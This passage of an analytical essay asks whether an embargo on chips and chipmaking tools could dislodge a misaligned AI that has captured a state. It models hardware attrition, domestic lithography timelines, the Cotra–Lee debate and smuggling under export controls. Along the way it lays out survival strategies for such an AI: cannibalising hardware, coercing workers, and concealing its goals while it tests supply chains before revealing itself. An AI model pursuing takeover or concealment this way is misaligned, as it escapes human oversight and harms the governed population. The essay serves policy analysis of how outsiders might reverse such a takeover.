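Here N₀ is the number of working chips when deliveries stop, t is the number of years since then, and λ is the attrition rate. Half the chips are gone after ln 2 / λ years, and 90% after ln 10 / λ years. The table starts with 100,000 chips and uses three rates: 3%, slightly below Titan's rough average; 9%, from Shilov's reading of the Meta run; and 30%, from *GATE*.

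| Attrition rate | Chips left after 5 years | Half gone after | 90% gone after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 86,000 | 23 years | 77 years |
| 9% a year | 64,000 | 7.7 years | 26 years |
| 30% a year | 22,000 | 2.3 years | 7.7 years |

(The formula applies λ continuously to a shrinking stock, so a rate of 30% removes about 26% of the original chips in the first twelve months.)

At a 30% failure rate, an embargo would noticeably reduce the AI's computing capacity within one American presidential term, so people outside could reasonably plan to wait, but at 3% the embargo would have to outlast several terms, which is too long for that plan to be reasonable.

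The formula assumes that an old chip is no more likely to fail than a new one. The 77-year figure is not a reliable forecast, because no one has run AI chips for anything like that long, and electronics wear out. Heat and repeated warming and cooling loosen connections, and materials corrode. If attrition were 3% a year for the first five years and then rose to 15%, half the chips would be gone after about 8.6 years instead of 23, and 90% after about 19 instead of 77. Losses in the first five years would be the same in both cases, so a government watching from outside could not use them to tell which case it was facing.

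Titan's resistor shows that many machines can also fail from age at around the same time. A state that bought most of its chips in one or two large orders would have many boards of the same design and age, perhaps with the same hidden flaw, so its losses might be slight for years and then heavy.

### What would slow the decline, and what would speed it up

Spare chips delay the decline until they run out. At a failure rate of 9% a year, a reserve equal to a fifth of the working stock would cover failures for a little over two years. Technicians can also strip broken servers for parts. A server with a failed power supply may contain eight working GPUs, and a server with one failed GPU still has seven working ones, so combining the two saves equipment that an ordinary operator might send away.

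Running chips at lower power would also help, because they would produce less heat, which was closely linked to failures on Titan. The owner would lose some computing power immediately but keep more of it later. That makes sense for a state with spare capacity and no prospect of deliveries, but little sense for a cloud company that wants to earn back the price of a chip before the next model appears. Commercial failure rates may therefore be higher than those a patient owner would see.

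Software can limit the damage from each failure. Li and colleagues tested this with DeepSeek V3, a large Chinese language model, on 80 of Huawei's AI processors. Their method removed the failed processor, moved its work to the others and resumed in about 10 seconds, compared with 83 seconds for restarting the whole system. The system could then keep running without the failed processor. DeepSeek V3 consists partly of many sub-networks called experts, only a few of which handle any one piece of text, and losing one in 32 of them barely affected its accuracy. The method was meant for single failures, not for a collapse of the network or the loss of several servers at once.

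More efficient software could offset attrition entirely. Alpine Macro's analysts say software updates have made the A100 two to three times faster than at its release. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on governments' ability to restrain AI, cites estimates that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. To offset 9% annual attrition, the AI would need to become only 1.09 times as efficient each year, and even 30% attrition would require a factor of only 1.35. In principle, the AI could keep up with the fastest estimated attrition by improving at about a quarter of the slowest estimated pace.

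The AI might not be able to count on this. The estimates concern training, and the computing power needed to run a model may not fall at the same rate. They also come from a world in which thousands of researchers share ideas and have more computing power for experiments each year, whereas the captured state would have to set aside chips for experiments from a shrinking stock. Some of the gains would require training a new model, and a misaligned AI could not be sure that its successor would share its goals. But the margin is so wide that even slow progress would be enough, which is a serious problem for the view that worn-out chips would bring such a state down.

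The equipment around the chips pulls the other way. A GPU is useful only while its server, power supply, cooling and network all work, so their failure rates add to its own:

λ(total) = λ(chip) + λ(server) + λ(power) + λ(cooling) + λ(network)

If only chips fail, at 3% a year, half the capacity is gone after about 23 years. If failures in the rest of the equipment disable another 5% a year, that time falls to about 8.7 years. Delta had eight system-wide outages during the study, and GPU errors caused none of them. The network caused three, the file system two, maintenance two, and a tornado that disturbed the power supply caused one.

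Network links fail often, but most failures are temporary. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (Borrill, 2026) reproduces an industry projection for a cluster of 20,000 GPUs with 100,000 optical links. It projects that a link would drop out briefly every three hours, but that one would fail permanently only about every four days, or about ninety times a year. These figures are assumptions from a presentation slide, not measurements. If they are roughly right, the state would need a small but steady supply of replacement links.

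Cooling and power equipment lasts longer than chips when someone maintains it. The planners at Jean Zay assume 20 years for the cooling system, 25 for the power equipment and ten for the computing nodes. Those lifetimes depend on a supply of pumps, seals and filters, which an embargoed state would run short of within months. When a chip fails, the rest of the data centre keeps running, but a hall that loses its cooling has to shut down thousands of chips within minutes. The smooth curve in the formula leaves out such sudden failures.

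### How much computing power control takes

How long the AI could hold on depends on how far its stock exceeds its needs. If it needs at least N(min) chips to stay in control, and the attrition rate is constant, the time it has is

t = ln(N₀ / N(min)) / λ

A state with twice the chips it needs falls short when half are gone, and one with ten times the chips it needs falls short when 90% are gone. The last two columns of the table therefore apply directly to these two cases.

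Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. According to Barnett, training a leading model takes 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, but a few GPUs can run a copy. The files of the largest openly available models come to about one terabyte, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so thirteen H100s would be just enough to hold one. Serving many users quickly takes more. Li and colleagues give at least 320 GPUs for the part of a DeepSeek V3 service that writes the answers, though an installation of that size handles a great many requests at once. If a state began with 100,000 chips and lost 90% of them, it could probably no longer train a leading model, but the remaining 10,000 would be enough for about thirty installations of that size.

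Wear alone is therefore very unlikely to shut the AI down. At a failure rate of 9% a year, 100,000 chips would take almost a century to fall to the sixteen or so that could comfortably run a single copy. Even at 30% a year, it would take 29 years.

But a single copy cannot govern a country. Policing and administration happen in thousands of places at once, so they need many copies, or installations large enough to do many people's work. The method of Davidson and colleagues, applied earlier to the Emirati campus, implies that one H100 does the work of between 0.01 and 100 people.

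Suppose an AI in an invented country of ten million people does the work of 100,000 police officers, censors and officials. If each chip can do the work of a hundred people, the AI needs only 1,000 chips. Starting with 100,000 and losing 9% a year, it would take about 51 years to fall to that number. If each chip does the work of one person, the AI needs all 100,000, and any failure leaves some work undone. If each chip does a hundredth of one person's work, the AI would need ten million chips and could never have taken over the work. These estimates of what a chip can do differ by a factor of ten thousand, while the attrition rates in the table differ by a factor of ten, so better data on hardware failures would resolve only a small part of the uncertainty.

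As its computers failed, the AI could also reduce the computing power it needed by cutting other uses before surveillance and by using small specialised models for routine police work. Other state functions would visibly decline long before policing did.

### Falling behind without falling apart

The state's computing power would fall much faster relative to its foreign rivals' than in absolute terms. If the world's stock of computing power grew 2.5-fold each year, in line with Epoch AI's estimate for chip sales, a captured state's share would fall to a tenth of its former level in about two and a half years, even if none of its chips failed. Losing 9% of its chips each year would shorten that time by less than three months.

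A foreign government planning to retake the country would therefore gain far more from a few years of its own growth than from the AI's computers wearing out, as long as the AI could not build its own factories in that time.

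## How soon could the AI make its own parts?

A cut-off works only if the state's capacity falls below what control requires before domestic substitutes arrive. The formula for a shrinking stock covers one side of this race. To add the other side, let p be the number of AI chips that the state's own factories make each year. The stock N then changes at the rate

dN/dt = p − λN

where λ is the attrition rate, and it eventually settles at p/λ. To keep N(min) chips running indefinitely, the AI has to make only λN(min) a year. If it needs 10,000 chips and loses 9% of them annually, that is 900 chips. A standard silicon wafer has room for about sixty processors of the largest size, so even if only one in five worked, 75 wafers a year would be enough. A large commercial factory starts many times that number every day.

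The AI would therefore need very few chips, but it would struggle to make any, because the first working chip takes nearly the same machines, materials and knowledge as the millionth.

### Self-sufficient AI

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could go on copying itself indefinitely after every human had died (*Self-sufficient AI*, Planned Obsolescence, 2026). More efficient software would provide the first extra copies. After that, the AI would have to mine quartz, turn it into wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build power stations to run them. Cotra thinks such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not will exist within ten, by early 2036.

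In another post for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines three thresholds that any sector of the economy could cross as it automates. A sector reaches *adequacy* when its machines could produce at least something without people. Farming has not reached it, because tractors and harvesters would stand idle if nobody could work on a farm. A sector reaches *parity* when removing the AI would slow it more than removing the people. It reaches *supremacy* when removing the people would raise output, as in chess, where a human partner makes a computer play worse.

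She applies the thresholds to AI research and to AI production, which includes chips, chip factories, power plants and the makers of factory tools. She expects research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity about two years later and supremacy within another year. The resulting AI systems would learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need, so production would depend mainly on building enough robots and putting AI in enough places.

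An embargoed state would need only adequacy, not parity or supremacy, because even a barely functioning factory could make 900 chips a year. But Cotra's thought experiment removes all the people and keeps the whole world's mines and factories, while an embargoed state would still have its workers but lose access to mines and factories abroad. A captured state might learn to make chips with human workers long before any robot could do the job alone. Or machines elsewhere might become fully self-sufficient while the captured state still has no lithography machine.

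### Ten years or fifty

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers robots and self-driving cars, thinks Cotra's dates are far too early. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, their 2026 debate in Asterisk magazine, he puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within twenty years below 10%. His median estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

Lee bases much of his case on how slowly simpler robots have spread. Six years before the debate, he saw Starship's delivery robots carrying lunches around a university campus and expected them to be everywhere soon. The company has grown a lot since then, but most places still don't have them. Lee expects it to take ten to twenty years to go from the first humanoid robot with all the abilities of a person to the 100 million or billion cheap, reliable ones that would replace human workers. Cotra replies that manufacturers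 already make humanoids in the thousands or tens of thousands, and she asks whether a clear trend of annual doubling would persuade him. If output started at 10,000 a year and doubled annually, it would reach about ten million a year after ten years.

Lee's examples are less convincing for an automated autocracy than for a market economy. He says delivery robots have spread slowly partly because profit margins are thin, and self-driving taxis partly because of regulators. An autocracy can write its own rules and run a robot factory at a loss. It would still face the physical obstacles he describes, and an embargo would make some of them worse.

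The first of these is the hand. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to lift an object without crushing it, which is much harder for robots than dancing. Cotra suspects that weak software holds robots back more than weak bodies do, as she thinks it did with self-driving cars. Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most jobs if people redesigned machines around them, for instance with bigger knobs. A state could do this in new factories, but it couldn't easily redesign the foreign machines it already had.

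Lee is more worried about repair. A robot makes no commercial sense if it has to go back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor. An AI with no alternative might keep using it anyway, provided it could still get motors, which mostly come from China.

Lee also asks what would happen if everyone who works in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving only the machines and textbooks. He thinks it might take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things that nobody has written down, such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could work out the rest by trial and error. Such training would help a captured state only if its AI had received it before the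 embargo. A Gulf monarchy with no advanced chip factories has no such workers to learn from, so its AI would have to rely on trial and error.

Lee says robots may do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, but somebody has to be there for the remaining 1%, and the same is true of thousands of other places. For Cotra, the problem is whether a robot can do that last 1%. An embargoed state has a different problem: the mine is in another country, so the state would have to find the mineral at home, do without it or smuggle it in.

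Cotra also thinks very intelligent systems could do without robots by inventing microscopic, partly biological machines that build copies of themselves from common materials. Such machines would make an embargo irrelevant. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks it could take decades. Neither of them has much evidence.

### Human workers under AI direction

Cotra and Lee come closer to agreement on a weaker milestone. Cotra describes an AI that keeps itself going with the help of unskilled people who wear cameras and earpieces and follow its instructions. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, but he hopes people would refuse to live that way. They disagree mainly about how many people the AI would need. Cotra thinks millions of robots might eventually need only thousands of human helpers, while Lee has tens of millions of people in mind. Cotra guesses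 that today's AI also depends on tens of millions, though she says nobody has mapped the whole production chain.

In a police state, people's willingness to work matters less. An automated autocracy could already watch its subjects, control their pay and food, and punish their families. Compulsion can work even for skilled labour, at least for a time. The Soviet Union imprisoned the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev in the late 1930s and had him design a bomber in custody.

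But it is harder to force an engineer to solve a problem than to force someone to carry a crate. An advanced chip takes hundreds of steps to make, and an unhelpful engineer can let a fault pass without appearing to sabotage anything. Cameras would help the AI supervise only if it knew what good work looked like, and it would be short of that unwritten knowledge.

Dependence on human labour also gives some power back to the population. Davidson and colleagues worry about AI-enabled rule because it removes the ruler's need for people who can refuse. An AI that has to staff mines and chip factories with conscripts needs such people again, so a strike could hurt it. Forcing the AI to depend on workers may be the most useful thing an embargo could do for reversal, although dictators have governed unwilling workforces for decades.

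If Lee's figure is roughly right, few autocracies have enough people. China has more than 700 million workers and could spare tens of millions. Russia has about 75 million, so it would have to divert a large share of them from other work. Most of the United Arab Emirates' eleven million inhabitants are foreigners. Its government could close the airports to keep them there, but that would give their home countries, including India and Pakistan, a strong reason to intervene.

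These totals are a poor measure of skill, and Lee's estimate is for a whole modern civilisation, so making a small stock of chips might take fewer people. But a single country cannot draw on foreign specialists. China is the only autocracy with both a very large workforce and engineers at almost every stage of chipmaking.

### China's attempt to replace foreign chip technology

China also provides the best evidence of how long substitution takes. The United States cut Huawei off from TSMC's factories in September 2020. According to *Huawei’s Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, phones with Huawei's own Kirin processors returned in August 2023, and the company says it has since shipped more than 100 million devices that use them.

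Three years is fast, but Huawei had not replaced everything it lost. China's largest contract chipmaker, SMIC, produced the country's 7-nanometre chips on lithography machines that Chinese companies had stockpiled from ASML before restrictions took effect, according to CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, a commentary from a Washington think tank. (The number is a label for a generation of technology, and smaller means newer. TSMC now makes 2-nanometre chips.)

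SMIC uses immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which focus light through water. They are older than the EUV machines that China cannot buy, and they reach 7 nanometres only by exposing the same layer of the chip several times. Each extra exposure adds errors. *China AI Chips*, by the consultancy ChoZan, gives a reported yield (the share of chips that work) of 20–40% for SMIC's 7-nanometre process, while competitive factories usually exceed 80%. SMIC does not publish its yield, and ChoZan is a weak source for it.

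The larger a chip is, the more likely it is to have a defect. If 80% of chips of a certain size have no defects, only about 26% of chips six times as large will have none (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). This is why TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026), an analysis by a company that takes chips apart, concludes that SMIC's newest process works for phone processors but is not viable for data-centre AI chips.

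China nevertheless makes AI chips in large numbers on the older processes. Cambricon, a Huawei competitor, aimed to deliver 500,000 in 2026, though meeting that target depends on SMIC's yields, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. Huawei's chairman says its Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China and that it cannot meet domestic demand, according to Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*. Nobody has independently checked the sales claim. The best Chinese chips are closer to what Nvidia released about five years ago than to its current products, according to CEIAS's *Where China’s AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026).

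Analysts disagree about what limits China's production of AI chips. The title of Liang and Li (2026), *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, points to a shortage of factory space. A year earlier, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) named high-bandwidth memory as the bottleneck. A summary of that report (*Huawei Ascend production ramp*, 2025) projects that the Chinese memory maker CXMT will produce about two million stacks of this memory in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. CXMT opened in 2016 and is still three to four years behind the leading memory makers, according to CEIAS.

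Making 250,000 to 300,000 new chips a year would be plenty for an AI whose only goal is to stay in control. If 9% of its chips were lost each year, that output would maintain a stock of about three million. Even at 30%, it would maintain at least 800,000. The same output would be a poor result for a country trying to overtake the United States, and Epoch AI does not expect China to close the gap this decade.

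### The machines behind the chips

For China, the race depends more on how long its foreign chipmaking machines keep working than on how fast chips fail. China makes all its advanced chips on ASML machines already installed there. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would ban servicing those machines as well as selling new ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmap examined*.

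The effort to replace those machines is much older than the embargo. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) opened in 2002 to develop DUV lithography. According to AI Futures Project and The Substrate's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (June 2026), SMEE sold about $50 million worth of one early DUV tool before dropping it for lack of interest. It built a 90-nanometre prototype in 2011 but never sold it commercially, and most of its customers have used its machines for chip packaging. SMEE now claims, in Global Times' *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (2026), that several of its machines have processed more than ten million wafers on Chinese production lines. Those are dry machines, which are less capable than the immersion machines SMIC needs.

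A state-owned company in Shanghai began building immersion machines only in July 2026, with about five planned for 2026 and roughly twenty for 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). The machines need more testing and are far from matching those of ASML, which plans to ship about 130 immersion machines in 2026. Some critical parts still come from Japan, and delays at Chinese suppliers are holding back output, according to bin.ua's *Конкурент ASML*.

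EUV is much further off. In early 2025 a government project completed a prototype that uses parts from old ASML machines and fills almost a whole factory floor. It produces EUV light but has not yet made a working chip, according to TrendForce (2026), a market research company. In October 2026 the start-up Langdao Silex showed a 15-watt light source and said 90% of its components were Chinese. Early versions of ASML's production machines had 125 to 150 watts, which was still too little for mass production, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. Another start-up, EUVIC Optics, raised about $7 million in November for a light source that it says is already good enough for inspecting chips, according to *На пути к передовому китайскому литографу* (2026).

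*China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) quotes South Korean specialists who think some of these announcements are meant to persuade Washington that its restrictions are pointless and to attract state funding. Experts Jo consulted doubt that China will have a viable EUV machine within ten years.

Materials are another weakness. Photoresist is the light-sensitive coating that carries the pattern onto the wafer, and Chinese producers have less than 1% of the market for the kinds that DUV machines use. It usually expires within about a year, so a stockpile would not last. But an AI that needed only a few dozen wafers a year would need very little photoresist. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, and the AI could strip most of the country's imported machines for parts to keep a handful running. A full embargo would probably cripple China's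 AI industry but leave the country able to make enough chips for a police state.

### Comparing the two clocks

AI Futures Project and The Substrate estimate when China will finish replacing these machines from how long others took. The chip industry took 30 years to get from the first experimental DUV tool in 1988 to commercial 7-nanometre production in 2018, or 27 years from ASML's first commercial DUV machine in 1991. ASML took eight to eleven years to reach that point from its 2007 machines, which were roughly as good as China's 2025 prototype. Adding these intervals to China's starting dates gives 2032 to 2038 for large-scale 7-nanometre production on Chinese immersion machines. The same method gives 2037 to 2044 for 5-nanometre production with EUV.

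The table compares these intervals with how long the AI would have enough chips at 9% annual attrition. Its stock would be sufficient for 7.7 years if it started with twice the chips it needs, or 26 years if it started with ten times the chips it needs.

| Starting point | Precedent | Time taken | Soon enough with twice the chips needed? | With ten times? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign machines already installed | Huawei's phone processors, 2020–2023 | 3 years | Yes | Yes |
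| A prototype immersion machine | ASML, from 2007 | 8–11 years | No, narrowly | Yes |
| No lithography industry | World chip industry, from 1988 or 1991 | 27–30 years | No | No, narrowly |

At 3% attrition, the AI would make its own chips in time unless it started with no lithography industry and only twice the chips it needed. At 30%, it would make them in time only if it already had foreign machines and ten times the chips it needed. The cut-off is therefore most likely to work against a state that hosts imported chips and has never made its own, such as a Gulf monarchy, and even there only if attrition is high or the state has few chips to spare.

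These precedents could overstate the time an AI would need. It would already know which approaches had worked. ASML tried liquid xenon in its EUV light source before switching to tin, and the AI could start with tin. Spies could steal designs, and AI could write much of the software and improve the simulations. The AI could also settle for older technology. Google made its first AI chip, which it began using in 2015, on a 28-nanometre process, and an immersion machine can print features of that class in a single exposure.

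They could also understate it, because nobody in the table was under a full embargo. ASML draws on 5,100 suppliers in many countries. Even the Chinese project bought second-hand foreign parts and hired former ASML employees. People on the project told Reuters that the EUV prototype would have been almost impossible without those employees' knowledge. A Gulf state under a well-enforced cut-off could not buy foreign parts or hire people with that experience.

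### Could AI make industry grow much faster?

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought argue that human precedents may be a poor guide. They expect growth in three stages. AI first directs human workers, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robot factories then build more robot factories, doubling in number about once a year. Finally, microscopic machines copy themselves within days or weeks. The first stage matters most here, since a captured state could start it immediately with its existing workers.

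This kind of growth multiplies what a country already makes. A state that makes no lithography lenses will still make none after ten doublings, so it must first build that industry, a task on which ASML and SMEE spent decades. Robots also depend on supply chains. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) examines how long factories take to build and whether suppliers could provide enough components, because robots, unlike software, cannot be copied. Rapid industrial growth would therefore help an AI in China far more than one in Abu Dhabi.

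### Testing the supply chain before a break

An AI that expected an embargo would want to know whether its substitutes for imported parts worked. The research group AI Impacts makes this point about a more extreme case, an AI that considers killing everyone. If that AI had never run the whole supply chain by itself, its future would depend on untested skills, and an AI with long-term goals has good reason to avoid that risk. The same reasoning would discourage an AI in a captured state from revealing itself before it had tested its substitutes.

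The AI could practise making its own parts first, while trade continues. AI Impacts argues that people would notice an AI making semiconductors or running its own power grid much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. A reader commented under the post that it overstates the problems an AI would face because it leaves out how the AI would try to get round them.

In an autocracy, the AI would hardly need to hide the practice. China has been trying to make its own lithography machines for more than twenty years, and dozens of governments are paying for "sovereign AI". An AI that advised a ruler to build domestic chip factories would be giving the same advice as many human advisers, so foreigners who watched every step would have no reason to suspect it.

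Practising under open trade has drawbacks. Chinese chipmakers have avoided domestic lithography machines whenever they could get ASML's, because the foreign machines give higher yields, and the domestic ones have improved slowly for lack of use. An AI in charge could order factories to switch, but it would lose output in the years when it was trying to build up a surplus. A partial trial might also miss a dependence on an imported chemical that the factory still had in stock. To be confident that it could manage without imports, the AI would have to run the whole supply chain without them for longer than its stocks lasted.

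AI Futures Project and The Substrate advise anyone following China's progress to ignore announcements and watch whether chipmakers use domestic machines on real wafers. The same sign would matter to a government considering an embargo. If the embargo began after those machines were in regular use, with domestic materials and parts, it would reduce the AI's output but would probably no longer threaten its hold on the country.

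## Could outsiders actually stop the supplies?

A cut-off is most likely to work when only a few companies make the goods, those companies' governments agree to withhold the goods, officials can trace each item to its final user, and no large country is willing to resell. The closest recent test is Russia, a large autocracy that depends on foreign electronics. Since Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain and others have tried to keep those electronics out of its weapons.

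### How the parts kept arriving

Russia could not have made the parts itself. Its factories produce 65-nanometre chips, about fifteen years behind American ones (Feldstein and Brauer, 2024, *Why Russia Has Been So Resilient to Western Export Controls*, Carnegie Endowment).

The controls only briefly reduced Russia's imports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. These imports averaged $2.2 billion a month in the first nine months of 2021. According to the analysis site Re:Russia, they fell by half in the early months of the war but recovered to $2.8 billion a month by the last quarter of 2022, more than before the invasion. Russia had also stocked up before the invasion, with purchases up 44% in October 2021 and double their usual level in December.

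Feldstein and Brauer report that Russia gets 98% of its electronic components through third countries. An analysis they cite found that intermediaries in China handled more than three-quarters of sales to Russia in late 2022, up from 22% a year earlier, though that share may have changed since. Kuzio's July 2026 article, *Russia Sustaining War Machine Despite Western Sanctions*, reports that some 4,000 of the roughly 6,000 firms that traded with sanctioned Russian arms companies were in China or Hong Kong. Kyiv Post puts the trade at roughly $7 billion over two years. The United Arab Emirates, which would itself be an obvious target for a chip embargo, exported fifteen times as many chips to Russia in 2022 as in 2021.

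The total flow of restricted goods is larger. About 10,000 Russian companies imported more than $22 billion of sanctioned products in 2024, according to customs records cited in The Insider's February 2026 investigation, *Suppliers of death*. Contractors for the leading arms manufacturers imported over $5 billion of that, though some of their purchases went to civilian customers.

Foreign parts turn up in the wreckage of Russian weapons. By August 2026 Ukrainian military intelligence had identified 5,816 foreign components in 202 Russian weapons systems, according to *78% of Iskander Navigation Microelectronics Are US-Origin*, published by B4Ukraine, which campaigns for tougher sanctions. The 78% covers only the identified components in the system that guides the Iskander-M ballistic missile. Analog Devices and Texas Instruments made about half of the American ones.

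The trade continued even though the few suppliers were all in countries that wanted to stop it, because the goods were too common to trace. The generator in Russia's Orlan-10 drone, which finds targets for artillery, contains a Texas Instruments chip that is also common in heating and air-conditioning systems. The company sells such chips to distributors by the million and doesn't know where most of them end up. Ordinary chips tolerate less heat than military-grade ones, so Russian engineers add heat sinks and insulation.

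The resellers are hard to stop too. Many are private companies with a few employees, and The Insider found that when Western governments sanction one, another soon replaces it. Feldstein and Brauer write that in 2024 American enforcement officers tracked violators mainly with Google searches and Excel spreadsheets.

### Higher costs and worse weapons

The controls did cause failures. In July 2025, Euromaidan Press' *Sanctions hit harder than bombs* summarised The Insider's examination of Russian court cases involving nine defence contractors. One contractor rejected Chinese replacement chips because they did not work with the defence ministry's software. Another received chips covered in scratches, a sign that they came from old circuit boards. A shipyard sued over an undelivered sonar system for two warships. The sonar's maker had tried Russian substitutes but found that they also contained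 foreign chips.

Court cases involving nine contractors show that a substitute can fail for reasons the buyer discovers only after installing it. They fall far short of establishing Euromaidan Press's conclusion that sanctions are dismantling Russia's war machine, because suppliers who deliver on time don't end up in court.

Prices also rose. Re:Russia attributes the increase to more complicated logistics but doesn't say how large it was. The think tank Chatham House, in an assessment from around mid-2024, says evasion also led to lower-quality components, unpredictable quantities and delays. Chatham House expected Russia's arms industry to decline for reasons including worn-out imported machine tools that sanctions made impossible to replace, component shortages, weak finances and a loss of skilled workers.

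There is some evidence that outsiders can restrict supplies of industrial equipment. Russia's imports of such equipment fell by roughly half in 2024, according to The Insider, and imports of Western-made equipment fell by 23% in value. A milling machine is much harder to hide than a box of chips, and it needs parts and software updates for years after delivery.

But Russia's weapons output has continued to grow. Kuzio cites the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's finding that Russia's arms industry expanded after the sanctions. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, says Russia can now produce up to 1,300 ballistic missiles a year. He has an interest in making the threat sound large, though B4Ukraine reports that Russia had fired more than 500 of them in 2026 by about August. The decline Chatham House expected may still come, since machine tools wear out slowly, but it has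 not happened after more than four years of controls.

An automated autocracy would probably be harder to starve of common electronics than Russia is. Russia uses up missiles and drones every night, while a government that only has to police its own population uses up far less equipment, so the same small supply of imports would last it longer.

But nobody has tried a complete embargo on Russia. At least half of the companies that supply its arms industry are still not under sanctions, according to Kuzio. In The Insider's view, Western governments deliberately spared some of the big metal and fuel producers because sanctioning them would raise prices at home. Governments that feared a misaligned AI might accept the higher prices.

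### Why AI chips should be easier to deny

The chips in a large AI data centre are easier to track than the ones in a drone's generator. TSMC makes nearly all the leading designs. Each processor costs tens of thousands of dollars, so its maker has a reason to know who is buying, and most are shipped in heavy servers that hold eight. A buyer who wants 100,000 also needs a building, a large grid connection and engineers, which are difficult to hide.

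But the high price of AI chips also makes smuggling them very profitable. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling. They had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 processors over about eight months. At roughly $30,000 each, that is a little over 5,000 chips. The total number of AI chips smuggled into China is very uncertain. CNAS estimated in 2025 that it was between ten thousand and several hundred thousand in 2024.

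A bigger case is still unproven. The US Commerce Department has investigated Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia processors, over possible smuggling to China, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026). Megaspeed denies breaking export rules and says it is cooperating, according to Review Nepal's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns Amid U.S. Scrutiny Over Chip Export Controls*.

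Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that the grey market in chips is growing faster than the agencies meant to contain it. It recommends controls at several points, including on access to models, because buyers will get around any single control.

### How little smuggling is enough

A smuggled chip replaces a broken one just as well as a home-made chip does. If a state makes p chips a year and smuggles in m, its stock eventually settles at

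N = (p + m) / λ

where λ is again the attrition rate. Take an invented state that makes no chips and bought 100,000 a year before the embargo. The table gives the stock it could maintain indefinitely, depending on how much of that trade outsiders stop.

| Share of trade stopped | Chips arriving each year | Stock at 9% attrition | Stock at 30% attrition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10,000 | 111,000 | 33,000 |
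| 99% | 1,000 | 11,000 | 3,300 |
| 99.9% | 100 | 1,100 | 330 |

If the AI needs 10,000 chips to stay in control, outsiders have to stop more than 99% of the trade if it loses 9% of its chips a year, or 97% if it loses 30%. The controls on Russia never came close to that. The Texas company alone handled enough chips to replace losses from a stock of 10,000 for almost six years at the 9% rate.

A leaky embargo could still badly hamper an AI trying to train leading models. If it got only a few thousand chips a year, of mixed types and from several sources, it would fall further behind every year, though it would still have enough to read messages and direct police.

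Small AI computers are even harder to stop. Ukrainian investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small module for running AI in robots and drones, in a Russian cruise missile. An automated police force would need many such modules, which are sold through the same kinds of shops and distributors as other electronics.

### Changing policy on sales to China

A cut-off also has to outlast the politicians who impose it. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200, then its second most powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers. Under a rule published the next month, officials would review export applications case by case instead of refusing them by default, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in sales?* (2026). The rule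 limited shipments to China and Macau to half the number sold to American customers and required independent testing in the United States. The government also charged a 25% tariff on the chips as they passed through the country.

Pressure from Nvidia was not the only reason American officials allowed sales of older chips to China. Some had concluded that the sales would slow China's efforts to replace those chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. This is a reasonable argument for trade with a rival, but the sales would weaken a later embargo, since each one adds to the stock the state would have when supplies stopped.

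By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved 21 applications covering 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips, according to a congressional committee's report described in Báo Quảng Ninh's *Mỹ chưa cần siết thêm hạn chế xuất khẩu chip Nvidia* (2026). Three days later, however, Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026) reported that no H200s had arrived. Chinese companies had pulled back after guidance from Beijing, which wanted them to use domestic chips. The Chinese government was also reportedly worried about hidden vulnerabilities because the H200s had to pass through American territory, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*.

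Nvidia recorded $2.4 billion in sales of H200s and related licensed products to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on 25 October, though about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland. On 17 November the company said it had stopped shipping them, but gave no reason. A day earlier, new American rules had barred advanced chips from foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers remotely, according to The Vanguard's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Those rules address a gap in any hardware embargo, because a state that cannot import a chip may be able to rent one abroad.

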